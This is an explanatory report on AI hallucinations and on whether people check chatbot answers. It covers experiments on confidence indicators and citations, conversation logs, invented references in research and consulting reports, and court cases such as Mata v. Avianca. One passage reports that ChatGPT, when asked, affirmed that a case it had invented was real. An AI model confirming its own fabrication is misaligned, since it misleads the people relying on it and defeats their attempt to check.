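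### The same questions with and without documents

Two tests from February 2026 together give the closest comparison for a current search product. Gemini 3 Pro got 28% of the SimpleQA questions wrong in Kalai and colleagues' test, while about 9% of the overviews that Oumi assessed gave a wrong answer to questions from the same set. The comparison is inexact because Google uses a customized model for its overviews, and Oumi could only assess questions for which it obtained an overview and its sources. If the missing questions were harder, the real improvement is smaller. But the gap is large enough that search very probably accounts for much of it.

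The table sets this beside three other comparisons.

| Test | Wrong without documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 on SimpleQA, with Google search | 28% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on similar scientists, with both profiles supplied | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 on legal questions, against tools with a legal database | 43% | 17% to 33% |
| Gemma, with insufficient text | 10% | 66% |

Retrieval works best when a question has a short answer stated plainly on a page that the system can find and give to the model. Legal questions benefit less because their answers depend on reading several cases together and knowing which still apply. When the retrieved text does not contain the answer, retrieval can do more harm than good, at least with a small model that fails to detect that the answer is missing.

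The links are less useful for finding the wrong answers that remain. Of every 100 overviews in Oumi's test, 91 answered the question correctly, but only 39 were also fully supported by their links. A reader who rejected every overview with an unsupported claim would lose 52 correct answers to avoid at most nine wrong ones. Checking only the sentence that answers the question would keep many of the 52, since the unsupported claim is often an added detail, but it would miss a wrong answer copied from a page that contains the same error.

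## Whether sources and confidence indicators make trust follow accuracy

People usually have to decide whether to believe an AI answer before they know whether it is right. Links and confidence indicators should help them trust right answers more than wrong ones, but many experiments measure only whether they raise or lower trust overall.

### What users take "confidence" to mean

Warren and colleagues ran three studies in the United States between March and June 2025. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month, and ran an experiment with 5,151 similar users.

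The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted chatbots to show how confident they were, but they interpreted percentages in conflicting ways. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview. An 85% chance of being right is a reason to check an important answer, but someone who thinks "85%" is the result of a check has a reason not to.

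In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure of an answer about health, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was among their least common ways of verifying an answer. They more often searched elsewhere online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did.

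In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The user in the chat asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block would accelerate, or what dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol doctors recommend. Half of the versions contained a wrong answer. One wrong answer advised watering the snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. Each answer came with either no indicator or one of five: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

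Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between indicators, or between any indicator and none. Trust varied slightly, and was highest with the plain label and lowest with the percentage.

The indicator's confidence level had a clearer effect. People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one, so the indicator affected their ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did. Warren and colleagues had attached both high- and low-confidence indicators to correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who believed the indicator was as likely to be misled as helped.

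When the participants then learned whether the answer was right, their trust in the chatbot rose by an average of 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't. The type of indicator no longer made a measurable difference, but this is weak evidence against indicators, because people don't need one once they know whether the answer is right. Trust fell somewhat more when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, which gives companies a commercial reason not to overstate confidence.

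The experiment's design limits what it can show about real use. Participants rated a picture of a chat and had no decision to make. They also couldn't open the sources, so the results show how people respond to seeing source icons. Reading the pages behind them might have a quite different effect.

### Marking doubt by word, by step or for the whole answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were correct. None of the participants had a medical occupation, and nearly all had a university degree. They could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

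One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw what the researchers call relation-level uncertainty, a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw token-level uncertainty, with words shaded a darker red when the model gave them a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
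|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. But people agreed more with both right and wrong answers, so they became no better at telling them apart. (A table in the same paper gives a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%, which would make the result worse.) The differences in the share of correct final answers were small enough to be due to chance.

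Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level shading reassures readers, which would make sense if readers take the unshaded words as approved. The shading is also a poor indicator of truth, because a model may assign high probability to a fact but split that probability between two synonyms.

The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People with the diagram followed links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people without any uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. People with the diagram answered about as accurately as those without it, which suggests that checking hadn't helped much with these questions. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right, the average score from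 tossing a coin.

### Citations that raise trust without supporting the answer

Readers can inspect a citation, so it could improve on a confidence score. But two experiments found that people give some credit even to citations that don't support anything.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults AI-written answers to nine search questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. Highlighting text by certainty lowered trust by 0.16 points, even when some highlights were green to mark high certainty.

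These effects are tiny, so the result hardly shows that a fake reference will persuade a doubtful reader. The more troubling finding is that valid and invalid references had the same effect on readers' ratings, even though readers clicked more and took longer when an answer had references.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some people got links that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, and one citation raised it almost as much as five, to 8.10 compared with 8.17. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, links found for the answer added about 0.39 points and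 random links about 0.13.

People hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they hovered over a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Irrelevant links seem to raise trust mainly when people don't look at them, though those who looked may already have had doubts. Discovering an irrelevant link also didn't make people trust the chatbot less on later questions.

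So few people looked at the citations that this can hardly explain the whole gap in ratings between valid and random ones. Different people saw each kind and asked different questions, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also analyzed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences seem more certain than they are.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

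If people ignore links because opening them is a chore, an obvious remedy is to put the evidence in the answer. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred panels that dropped down within the chat to pop-up windows. They also liked excerpts, which showed which part of a source the chatbot had used.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) tested how people use evidence that is easy to inspect. Participants without special expertise judged factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. They used the evidence consistently, whether the system was right or wrong and whatever its stated certainty. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. They also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the experiment had removed the sources' names. An interface that shows excerpts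 should therefore also show who published them.

These results suggest that easy access gets people to read evidence, but they can still miss an error that the evidence would expose. In a pilot test reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed an answer that contradicted one of its supporting sources, and only one identified the error. Six caught a different kind of mistake, where the answer broke a requirement stated in the task, such as having a lock installed within a week. To catch this mistake, they only had to compare the answer with the instructions.

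### Warnings about health risks

A fuller warning than the usual banner might teach people when to be careful. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 Americans in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes". The others first read cards that explained particular risks, each with an example. In one example, a user who mentions a partner asks about starting a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Some people got cards specific to health, and some also learned how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five conversations about health.

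The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, while explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. But people became no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, scoring 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance.

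The results varied between people. With the cards, people who knew more about AI felt more confident about deciding when to use it, while people who disliked analytical thinking felt less confident. Among people who saw only the usual line, those with the least understanding of language models trusted them most, and the cards narrowed that gap.

The warnings also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over ordinary search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition, but had little effect on the preference for chatbots as companions. That seems reasonable, since a wrong dose is more dangerous than a clumsy expression of sympathy. But Zhou and colleagues didn't ask participants to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the results can't show whether the lower trust would have led to better decisions, or whether people who felt confident about when to use a chatbot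 were good at judging it.

### Why the measures disagree

Agreement and decision accuracy can change in different directions because they count the acceptance of wrong answers in opposite ways. Suppose a share p of a system's answers is right, and people accept a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

agreement = pa + (1 − p)b

correct decisions = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

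A rise in b increases agreement and reduces correct decisions. In the word-shading experiment, p was one half, and a and b each rose by about six percentage points. Agreement therefore rose by about six points, while the gains and losses in correct decisions canceled out.

The conclusion about word shading would change with a more accurate system, as it did for the explanations that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, word shading would have raised correct decisions from 79% to 84%. Researchers therefore need to report a and b separately, so that readers can calculate the result for a system of any given accuracy or give more weight to the more harmful kind of mistake.

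Trust ratings are further removed from decisions because they usually concern the system in general. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 180 people used an assistant to plan things like a trip or a dinner. For half of them, the assistant began by asking two questions about their preferences. These people spent less time reviewing its answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement. Their general trust in the assistant was no different from the other group's, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

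Two measures with similar names can also rank the same designs differently. Palod and colleagues, who asked people to judge AI answers to exam problems, define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They conclude that one-sided explanations increase it compared with giving no explanation, but in their figures false trust was lower with arguments for the answer (44%) than with the bare answer (47%). People who saw those arguments accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. They also accepted many more of the right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller part of everything they accepted. For total harm from errors, the more relevant measure is the share of wrong answers that people accept.

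Asking people whether an explanation helped them is even less reliable. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called a full reasoning trace helpful, but correctly judged whether it was right 56% of the time. When they called the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly.

The table shows which outcomes each experiment measured, and whether people got better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

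| Cue | Experiment | Outcome measured | Did appropriate reliance improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence indicators and source icons | Warren and colleagues | Ratings of accuracy and trust | Not measured |
| Uncertainty by word, argument or whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | Agreement, checking, correct decisions | No |
| References and highlighting | Li and Aral | Trust, willingness to share | Not measured |
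| Valid or random citations | Ding and colleagues | Trust | Not measured |
| Warnings about health risks | Zhou and colleagues | Trust, confidence in deciding | Not measured |
| Questions about the user's preferences | Zheng and colleagues | Acceptance, time spent, trust | Unclear, but people accepted more flawed answers |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | Acceptance, correct judgments | Possibly, but with only 25 people per group |

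Four of the seven studies didn't measure appropriate reliance. The clearest improvement, which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found with links to real sources, was modest.

### Tests with uninformative confidence values

Defenders of confidence indicators can reply that most of these experiments tested unreliable indicators, which couldn't be expected to help people judge which answers to trust. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, and Li and Aral deliberately made their cues "orthogonal to the generative information itself". Villavicencio and colleagues used scores from a real model but didn't calibrate them, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems might show. Some of their participants noticed that poor answers could come with high confidence scores.

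Some evidence supports this reply. When Steyvers and colleagues matched an answer's wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

More accurate confidence indicators may have only a modest effect. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, correctness and the level of confidence each changed accuracy ratings by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and neither effect depended on the other. If right answers had always come with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, the gap between their ratings would probably have been about 0.3 points, twice the gap from correctness alone but only a third of the typical spread between people's ratings. Participants saw only one answer, so this estimate may be too low for regular users, who could learn from experience that an indicator is reliable.

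The reply also doesn't account for people's trust in broken and random citations. Those experiments measured how people respond to bad references, which real products sometimes produce.

Calibrated confidence scores may also fail to improve decisions when people can only accept or reject an answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Among answers with the same score, people couldn't tell which were wrong. Someone with no knowledge of the subject should accept a yes-or-no answer whether its score is 60% or 95%, so the score doesn't affect their decision.

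A confidence score is much more useful if people can also check the answers. Suppose a system marks 80 answers "95%" and 20 answers "40%", and the marks are accurate, so four of the first group and 12 of the second are wrong. If a user has time to check 20 answers and finds every error in them, checking the "40%" answers would catch 12 of the 16 errors, while checking 20 at random would catch about three. Rejecting all the "40%" answers without checking would avoid the same 12 errors but lose eight right answers.

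### What a decisive field trial would measure

A convincing test would take place in a product people already use, with a confidence score that the company has calibrated on earlier answers of the same kind. The company could randomly assign users to see no indicator, the system's average accuracy beside every answer, or the calibrated score for each answer. Comparing the last two groups would separate the value of the information in the score from the effect of seeing a number.

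Experts who don't know which group an answer came from would then grade a sample of the answers. The main result would be how often people in each group acted on right answers and on wrong ones. An airline, for example, could record whether customers followed its chatbot's advice about when to claim a refund. It should also record which answers people checked and how long the checking took, because a good indicator might lead people to check the doubtful answers more often without changing how much they check overall. Harmful errors should count for more than trivial ones.

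The trial should last for weeks, so that users can learn how far to trust the score and researchers can see whether they gradually stop checking high-scoring answers, including the few that are wrong. It should also record how much users know about the subject. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when no explanation was shown. Those who couldn't solve the problem judged only 47% correctly, and did better with most kinds of explanation.

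Such a trial would need about 1,600 wrong answers from different users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 45%. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, experts would have to grade about 16,000 answers per group, though they could grade fewer by sampling more heavily from those with low scores. Few university researchers could afford this, and they don't control the products. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on their own search engines, and doubt that the companies would publish the results.

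## Whether people check answers, and who bears the cost when they do not

Until a company runs and publishes such a trial, the evidence on whether people check answers comes mostly from saved conversations and self-reports. Designers need that evidence to judge how far they can rely on users as the last check.

### What users do next in real conversations

Biswas and Lin looked for checking in 98,007 English-language conversations from ShareChat, a collection of chats that people had made public, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers record their chats with ChatGPT. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs, and used a language model to classify the messages. A message counted as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and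 as accepting if the user carried on from the answer without doing either. A quarter of the pairs were excluded because the answer contained nothing checkable or the reply didn't engage with it.

In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Probably more than half of these were challenges. For example, after accepting one answer, users checked the next one 8.2% of the time and challenged it 10.1% of the time. Someone who challenges an answer has usually noticed a problem already, so the share of plausible-looking answers that users question must be well below 28.7%.

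Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most skeptical tenth of those with at least five usable pairs, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because users see a faulty command fail but get no error message for a false sentence in an essay.

Some features of an answer made questions more likely. The table gives the odds of each reaction, relative to accepting the answer, with each feature present compared with absent.

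| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Words expressing uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| A suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| A disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| A written web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| A refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

These are associations and may not be causal. Disclaimers may go with more questions because chatbots add them to answers on risky subjects, and people who object to a refusal are often not checking a fact. The figures for web addresses come from a statistical model with coarser controls, because so few answers included one. Together, the features of an answer barely predicted the user's reaction, with a score of 0.55 where chance gives 0.5. Adding the topic, the language model and the length of the answer raised the score only to 0.62.

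### What the logs cannot show

These records don't show whether a user opened a link or searched in another window, and Biswas and Lin's method counts a user who did so as accepting the answer if their next message moves on. The study also covers only answers that received a reply, so it leaves out the last answer in each conversation, which is often the one a person acts on. Nobody graded the answers, so the 28.7% that users questioned may not be the ones that were wrong.

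The model's labels are another source of uncertainty. One person reviewed a sample without seeing them and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" labels. If all the mistaken "accepting" labels were really checks or challenges, the true share would be about 40%.

Even a visible check may be worth little if the user only asks the chatbot "Are you sure?", because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. In 2023, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had made up was real, and it answered that it was.

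### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can cover checks made outside the chat, but people may not describe their habits accurately. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how they used ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the 187 who used them, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said sometimes and 11% said never. In Warren and colleagues' larger American survey, almost nobody claimed to verify every time. Some participants in the German-language study contradicted themselves, saying that they checked everything and then that they relied on machine-written summaries without checking them.

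About two-thirds of the users had come across a hallucination. Forty-nine percent of users reported no change in their trust, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a large one. Many adjusted their trust to the task. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put their trust at 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct.

This is a sensible way to divide effort, provided people can recognize when an answer needs checking. Ryser and colleagues found that 58% of those who had met hallucinations recognized them by the poor quality of the content, and several participants checked only answers that seemed strange. Both methods would miss a well-written false answer. Some of the reported loss of trust came from the survey itself, which showed people an example of a hallucination that a few had not known was possible.

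In a review of research on consumers and AI advisers, described by the economic consultancy Analysis Group (2026), Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (consulting a source about it) and reliance (using it in a decision). They argue that earlier studies often confuse the three. Designers can't use a survey that measures only skepticism to estimate how many wrong answers users will catch before acting on them.

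### Invented references in published research

Scientific papers offer a stricter test of whether people check answers, because looking up a title to see whether a cited paper exists takes only a minute, and authors, reviewers and editors all have a professional reason to care. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025.

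Zhao and colleagues extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large indexes of scholarly work, finding matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed non-academic items, such as news articles, and repaired badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar. Some real references fail every search because of formatting faults or because no index covers them, so they measured how common failures were before chatbots came into wide use and counted only the excess over that baseline as invented.

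The baseline was steady until late 2022. The table shows the estimated excess in August 2025.

| Collection | Share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

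If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that write reference lists automatically. If so, tools that retrieve real documents have not prevented invented references and may have added to them.

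An excess over a baseline can't prove that a model invented any particular reference. But the excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and it is hard to think of another cause for such a sharp rise in four separate collections. The count is more likely to be too low than too high. It covers only invented titles and excludes any title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, so it misses invented references that enough authors have copied.

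Papers with one or two bad references among many good ones became much more common, while papers in which at least half the references failed to match became only slightly more common, so a few careless authors do not account for most of the rise. Authors with few earlier publications and those working alone or in small teams had higher rates of bad references, and they have fewer colleagues to notice a title that doesn't sound right.

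Later checks removed few of the invented references. Moderators at arXiv do not audit reference lists, and an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted there appeared on the site. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review. The highest-impact journals had lower rates, but a journal's standing made no consistent difference across the broad middle range.

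More than 99% of references in three of the four collections are unaffected. But a reference is about the easiest claim to check, and each nonexistent one got past at least one person named on the paper. The harm falls largely on others. A reader wastes time looking for a paper that doesn't exist, or finds a Google Scholar entry that was created because other papers cite it, and takes that as confirmation.

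### A consulting report and the courts

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies were using AI agents. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an audit by GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding faulty citations, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. One passage said a Japanese railway had AI agents that recommend trips, but the 2019 press release it cited doesn't mention AI.

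GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the report's claims, and found that 12 did, seven did in part and 14 did not. Looking up the titles alone would not have reliably shown which claims were supported, since only one of the five accurately cited sources fully supported its claim, while 11 sources with faulty citations did. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, but according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the *Financial Times* verified them, and UBS, the British health service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. The firm had helped produce a 2025 survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it, according to Ryser and colleagues.

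KPMG lost a marketing document and some reputation, while Deloitte's Australian firm agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references. A later installment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines four reports by PwC, and GPTZero has also found invented references in work by Ernst & Young.

Court records are the best record of what happens when people do not check answers. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT about a case it had invented was working on *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting invented precedents and standing by them after the other side could not find them. The decision is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin.

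Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that by late December 2025 the database had an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them written that year. Vaquill, a legal software company, reports that it had 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, so the total tripled in less than ten months. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder. But the list includes only cases in which a court wrote about the problem, so it misses invented precedents that nobody noticed. In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that even Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the leading firms in New York, had admitted to AI errors in a court filing.

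### Whether the signer, the operator or the developer should answer for errors

In these court cases, the person who signs a filing has the duty to check it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show, existing law supports the argument or there is a serious case for changing it. The judge in *Mata* saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Some courts now state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a change to one state's rules that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers who buy a specialist research tool still have this duty, and UNC Law Library notes that such tools hallucinate too, citing a 2026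 appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*.

That principle suits a lawyer, who knows what is at stake and can look up a case in minutes, much better than it suits an airline's customer. Air Canada argued that its customer could have found the correct bereavement rule elsewhere on its website, and even that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments in 2024. It wrote that the airline had not explained why customers should have to compare one part of its website with another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply to any company that puts a chatbot on its own site and leaves the checking to its customers.

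Developers are arguably best placed to reduce errors for everyone at once, but courts have been slower to hold them responsible. In 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had seen the warnings about errors, checked the story and did not believe it. By contrast, a German court that year ordered xAI, which both developed and operated the Grok chatbot, to stop it from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

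The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give injured people another way to claim. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, includes software and AI systems, and does not require claimants to prove that the maker was negligent. But it covers harm such as injury and damage to property, so it might help a patient who took a wrong dose but not a traveler who lost a refund. It also excludes pure information from its definition of a product, and courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer counts as pure information. The summaries of training data that developers must publish are too general to explain a particular error, so they will be of little help to claimants who do need to prove negligence.

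These decisions are more consistent than the three positions suggest. The lawyer had a duty to check and could do so easily, while the airline's customer had a reasonable excuse for not checking. In the Georgia case the user did check, and that helped the developer. Courts seem to accept users as the last check when they have the skill, the means and a clear reason to look. A company designing for the general public can't assume that its users have all three.

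### A hypothetical: when checking pays

Suppose a consultant uses a chatbot to draft a report with 40 factual claims, 5% of which are wrong. Checking a claim takes four minutes, which costs $4 at $60 an hour, and a check finds 90% of the errors. A claim is worth checking when the loss the check is expected to prevent exceeds its cost, which here means any claim where an error would cost more than $4 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about $89.

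In this report, 36 claims are background, and an error in one would cost $20. The other four support the client's decision, and an error would cost $2,000.

| What the consultant checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $436 | $436 |
| Ten claims at random | $40 | $338 | $378 |
| All 40 claims | $160 | $44 | $204 |
| The four high-stakes claims | $16 | $76 | $92 |

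Checking only the high-stakes claims costs the least. Checking every claim is right when an error in any of them would be expensive, as in a court filing. If each invented precedent would cost the lawyer $5,000, a $4 check saves $225 on average.

When the error rate is known, checking only a random sample is never the best choice, because if checking one claim is worthwhile, so is checking the next similar one. Sampling is useful when the rate is unknown. Suppose a shop has 1,000 machine-written product descriptions, an error in one costs $50, and checking is worthwhile only if more than about 9% are wrong. The shop thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Checking none would cost $5,500 on average, and checking all of them $4,550. If the shop first checks 30 and continues only if it finds at least three errors, the average cost falls to about $3,250.

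By the same arithmetic, a more accurate system can leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose an error in a claim would cost $200. At an error rate of 5%, checking pays, and 0.5% of such claims stay wrong. If the developer cuts the error rate to 1%, checking pays only when an error would cost more than $444, so a sensible user stops checking and 1% stay wrong. The user is still better off, with an expected cost of $2 a claim instead of $5, but twice as many errors reach other people. If software could do the same check for three cents, checking would pay even at the lower error rate for any loss above about $3.

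All of this assumes that the person who checks also bears the loss. If the consultant would bear less than about 4% of the loss from a $2,000 error, and the client the rest, even the high-stakes checks would cost the consultant more than they saved. Fines and refunds raise the consultant's share, which is a good reason to hold the signer responsible. They don't help a customer who bears the whole loss but has no reason to suspect the answer. In that case, the company that runs the chatbot can usually check its own rules far more cheaply than the customer can.
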